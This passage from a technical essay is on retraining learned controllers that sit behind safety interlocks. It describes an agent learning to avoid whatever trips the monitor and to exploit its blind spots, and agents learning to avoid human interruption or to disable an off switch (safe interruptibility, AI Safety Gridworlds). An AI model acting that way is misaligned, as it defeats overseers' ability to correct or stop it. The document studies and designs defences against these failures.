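The proof assumes that the same filter stays in place after training, so it doesn't conflict with the poor results Yang and colleagues got when they removed theirs. The proof is less useful for a controller that can lose all authority. A filter corrects one command while the network keeps steering, so an unsafe proposal may go unpenalised. After a trip, the network may be off for seconds or until a person responds. Designers would have to include that lost time in the training or penalise trips directly, because otherwise training would not discourage the network from causing them.

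### Avoiding the trigger instead of the hazard

A penalty for trips teaches the network to avoid whatever trips the monitor, which may not be what endangers the plant. The two were nearly the same in the rover simulations, because the monitor had perfect sensors and a perfect model, but they could differ on a real rover. Suppose the forward sensor is stuck at 2 m, as in the earlier example. Driving straight at a narrow post then never causes a trip, while steering around posts that the other sensors can detect sometimes does. Retraining could teach the network to prefer the direction in which the monitor can't detect narrow posts, which would make the rover more dangerous even though it tripped less often.

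None of the experiments above tested for this. The closest evidence comes from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which agents learned a version of the game Snake behind a shield that blocked risky moves. When they later played without the shield, they were worse at avoiding collisions than agents trained without one, even if they had lost 100 points for each blocked move. The suggested explanation is that the penalty applied to moves that could lead to a collision later, not to the moves that caused one, which made the danger harder to learn. These agents failed to learn about the hazard, which is less worrying than learning to exploit the monitor's blind spots.

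A falling trip count is weak evidence that a retrained controller is safer if the training penalised trips. Phan and colleagues measured the rover's improvement by counting the same trips they had penalised. A better test would use a measurement that was not used in training, such as contacts recorded by a bumper switch or clearances measured by a fixed camera. Designers can also score the controller on the hazard itself. The published score for the insulin controller, for example, depends on the patient's blood sugar, with the largest deductions when it is dangerously low.

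### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes a controller should learn nothing from losing control. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5 points at most, so the robot learns to avoid them by staying in and sorting boxes, even though its owners wanted it to go out.

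To define the behaviour they want, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s).

Here π is what the agent would do by itself, π_INT is what the interruption makes it do, I(s) is the chance that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap on how often interruptions take effect. The agent is safely interruptible if π eventually becomes as good as the best behaviour for a world with no further interruptions.

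Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, the kind of rule that Lazarus and colleagues used to train their parachute monitor, values an action as if the agent will take the best available action next. A similar rule called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. If the immediate score is 0, the discount is 0.9, the agent's best next action is worth 10, and the interruption forces one worth 2, Q-learning gives the first action a value of 9, but Sarsa gives it 1.8. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

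*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a test in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off switch. According to the paper, Sarsa needs a modification, and so do policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every method of this general type can easily be modified. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once, as the controllers in a large plant might.

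The proof for Q-learning has limits that matter for an interlock. It covers a finite set of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, so interruptions cannot be certain. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ rises as 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps θ is only 0.93, so about 7% of interruptions would fail to happen, which no designer would accept in an interlock. Other constants give a smaller gap but leave the agent less chance to explore. Simulating the blocked commands, as Phan and colleagues do, could supply the missing experience without carrying them out, but that experience would be only as accurate as the simulation model. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and only to an agent that stores its values in a table instead of a neural network.

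Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if interruptions were not part of its task, whereas Phan and colleagues want the network to learn to avoid them. Even Q-learning would learn to avoid trips if each one subtracted 20,000 points from its score. The right choice depends on why the controller lost authority. If the network proposed an unsafe command, it should learn from the trip. But a penalty could teach the network to keep away from operators if one had stopped the rover to let a visitor pass.

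The retraining program therefore needs data on the cause of each trip, and it should not penalise the controller for operator stops or confirmed nuisance trips. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can also introduce bias.

### Repairing only the part that failed

Retraining adjusts weights that affect the network's behaviour everywhere, so fixing one mistake can cause another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by changing only selected commands. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command for each. A verification program calculates every state the plant could reach. If any is unsafe, the program looks for a different command for the cell where the problem arose.

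If no command there can still prevent the failure, the program moves back one step at a time until it finds a point where a different command would have kept the plant safe. It also checks that its repairs don't require different commands in the same cell. It changes the controller only in the cells it repairs. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks. However, the search can end without an answer, and most neural networks do not have cells of this kind.

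*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a plant whose surroundings change, for example when someone puts a new obstacle in a mine. The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and its safety proof unchanged outside the box. Inside, it first tries to adapt only the proof. If that fails, it adjusts the controller too, and as a last resort it retrains the controller for that box. It then checks that the plant can cross the edge of the box in either direction without invalidating the proof.

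The method succeeded in all its simulated tests and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most of them. The repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on average than the originals. But the method needs a controller that already had a safety proof, and most learned controllers lack one.

Sometimes the learned controller was right and the monitor too cautious. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, leave the learned controller unchanged and try to enlarge the recoverable region. In their teaching example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, but the fallback is proven to keep it there only from values between −1 and 2. When the learned controller tries to move x to 4, the system determines that the fallback could keep x within its limits from there and adds the new values to the region. From 6,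 the fallback would have let x rise above 8, so the system patches the fallback to bring x down first. After one more patch, the region runs from −1 to 8.

This can prevent a nuisance trip from happening again, but it changes the parts of the system that the safety argument depends on. An error in a patch to the fallback could lead to an accident, rather than to another trip as with the learned controller. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore have the system verify each change before using it.

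*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a system that monitors for shifts in conditions. When it detects one, it both retrains its neural network and calculates new settings for the controller that uses the network. Anyone approving the result would have to consider the two changes together.

### Whether the old approval still applies

In the rover tests, every return put a new version of the network in charge, so a controller that an engineer approved on Monday would no longer have been the one running on Tuesday. Phan and colleagues can accept this because their safety proof doesn't depend on the network. If designers require a person's approval because they don't fully trust the monitor, the approval should lapse whenever the weights change.

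International standards give only partial guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, offers advice but sets no requirements; a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. The report classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety. One category covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs that function. A learned controller behind an interlock fits this category, since retraining could make trips rarer or more frequent. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes measures that apply once the vehicle is in use.

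The established standards are stricter about the protective equipment. IEC 61511 requires a plant's owner to analyse and authorise a change to a safety system before making it. At all but the lowest of its four safety levels, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software and against reconfiguring such software while it runs. Patching the fallback during operation would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The advice does not cover retraining the learned controller, as long as the safety case makes no claim about that controller, but a plant could still sensibly analyse and authorise the retraining in the same way.

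The simplest arrangement is to retrain a copy of the controller. The plant stays on its fallback, or resumes with the approved version if that is still fit to run, until the copy passes its tests. An engineer would replay the recorded trip, run the copy through situations that the old version handled well, and compare the two versions' performance, because updates can make a controller worse at its job, as the rover's network was after 20,000 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the copy would trip in fewer than one run in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 independent simulated runs without a trip. A local repair needs less testing if the engineer can confirm that nothing else has changed.

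If trips are too frequent for an engineer to approve each new version of the controller, the engineer could instead approve the procedure for retraining and testing it. The approval would fix the training method, the tests, the pass marks, and a limit on how far the commands may differ from those of the last version that a person examined. Software could then return control to any version that meets these requirements. This is a form of automatic return, so it suits plants that have a reliable monitor and can tolerate the worst case.

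A separate program should record which version is running, because a fault in the retraining program could otherwise put an untested network into service under an old approval. This separate program can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights as it loads them, and the interlock can block any network whose fingerprint doesn't match the approval. The log should also show the version that the new one came from, the trips used in training, and the test results. The plant should keep the previous version in case the new one performs worse.

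Retraining can also affect the monitor. A boundary monitor with a fixed limit still works, but a monitor that scores the network's internal activity may have a threshold based on good runs of the old version. Engineers would have to record new runs and set the threshold again before relying on that monitor.

The count of interlock trips toward a controller's retry limit should carry over from one version to the next until a person has examined the new version. If every update reset the count, a controller that retrained after each trip would never reach the limit.
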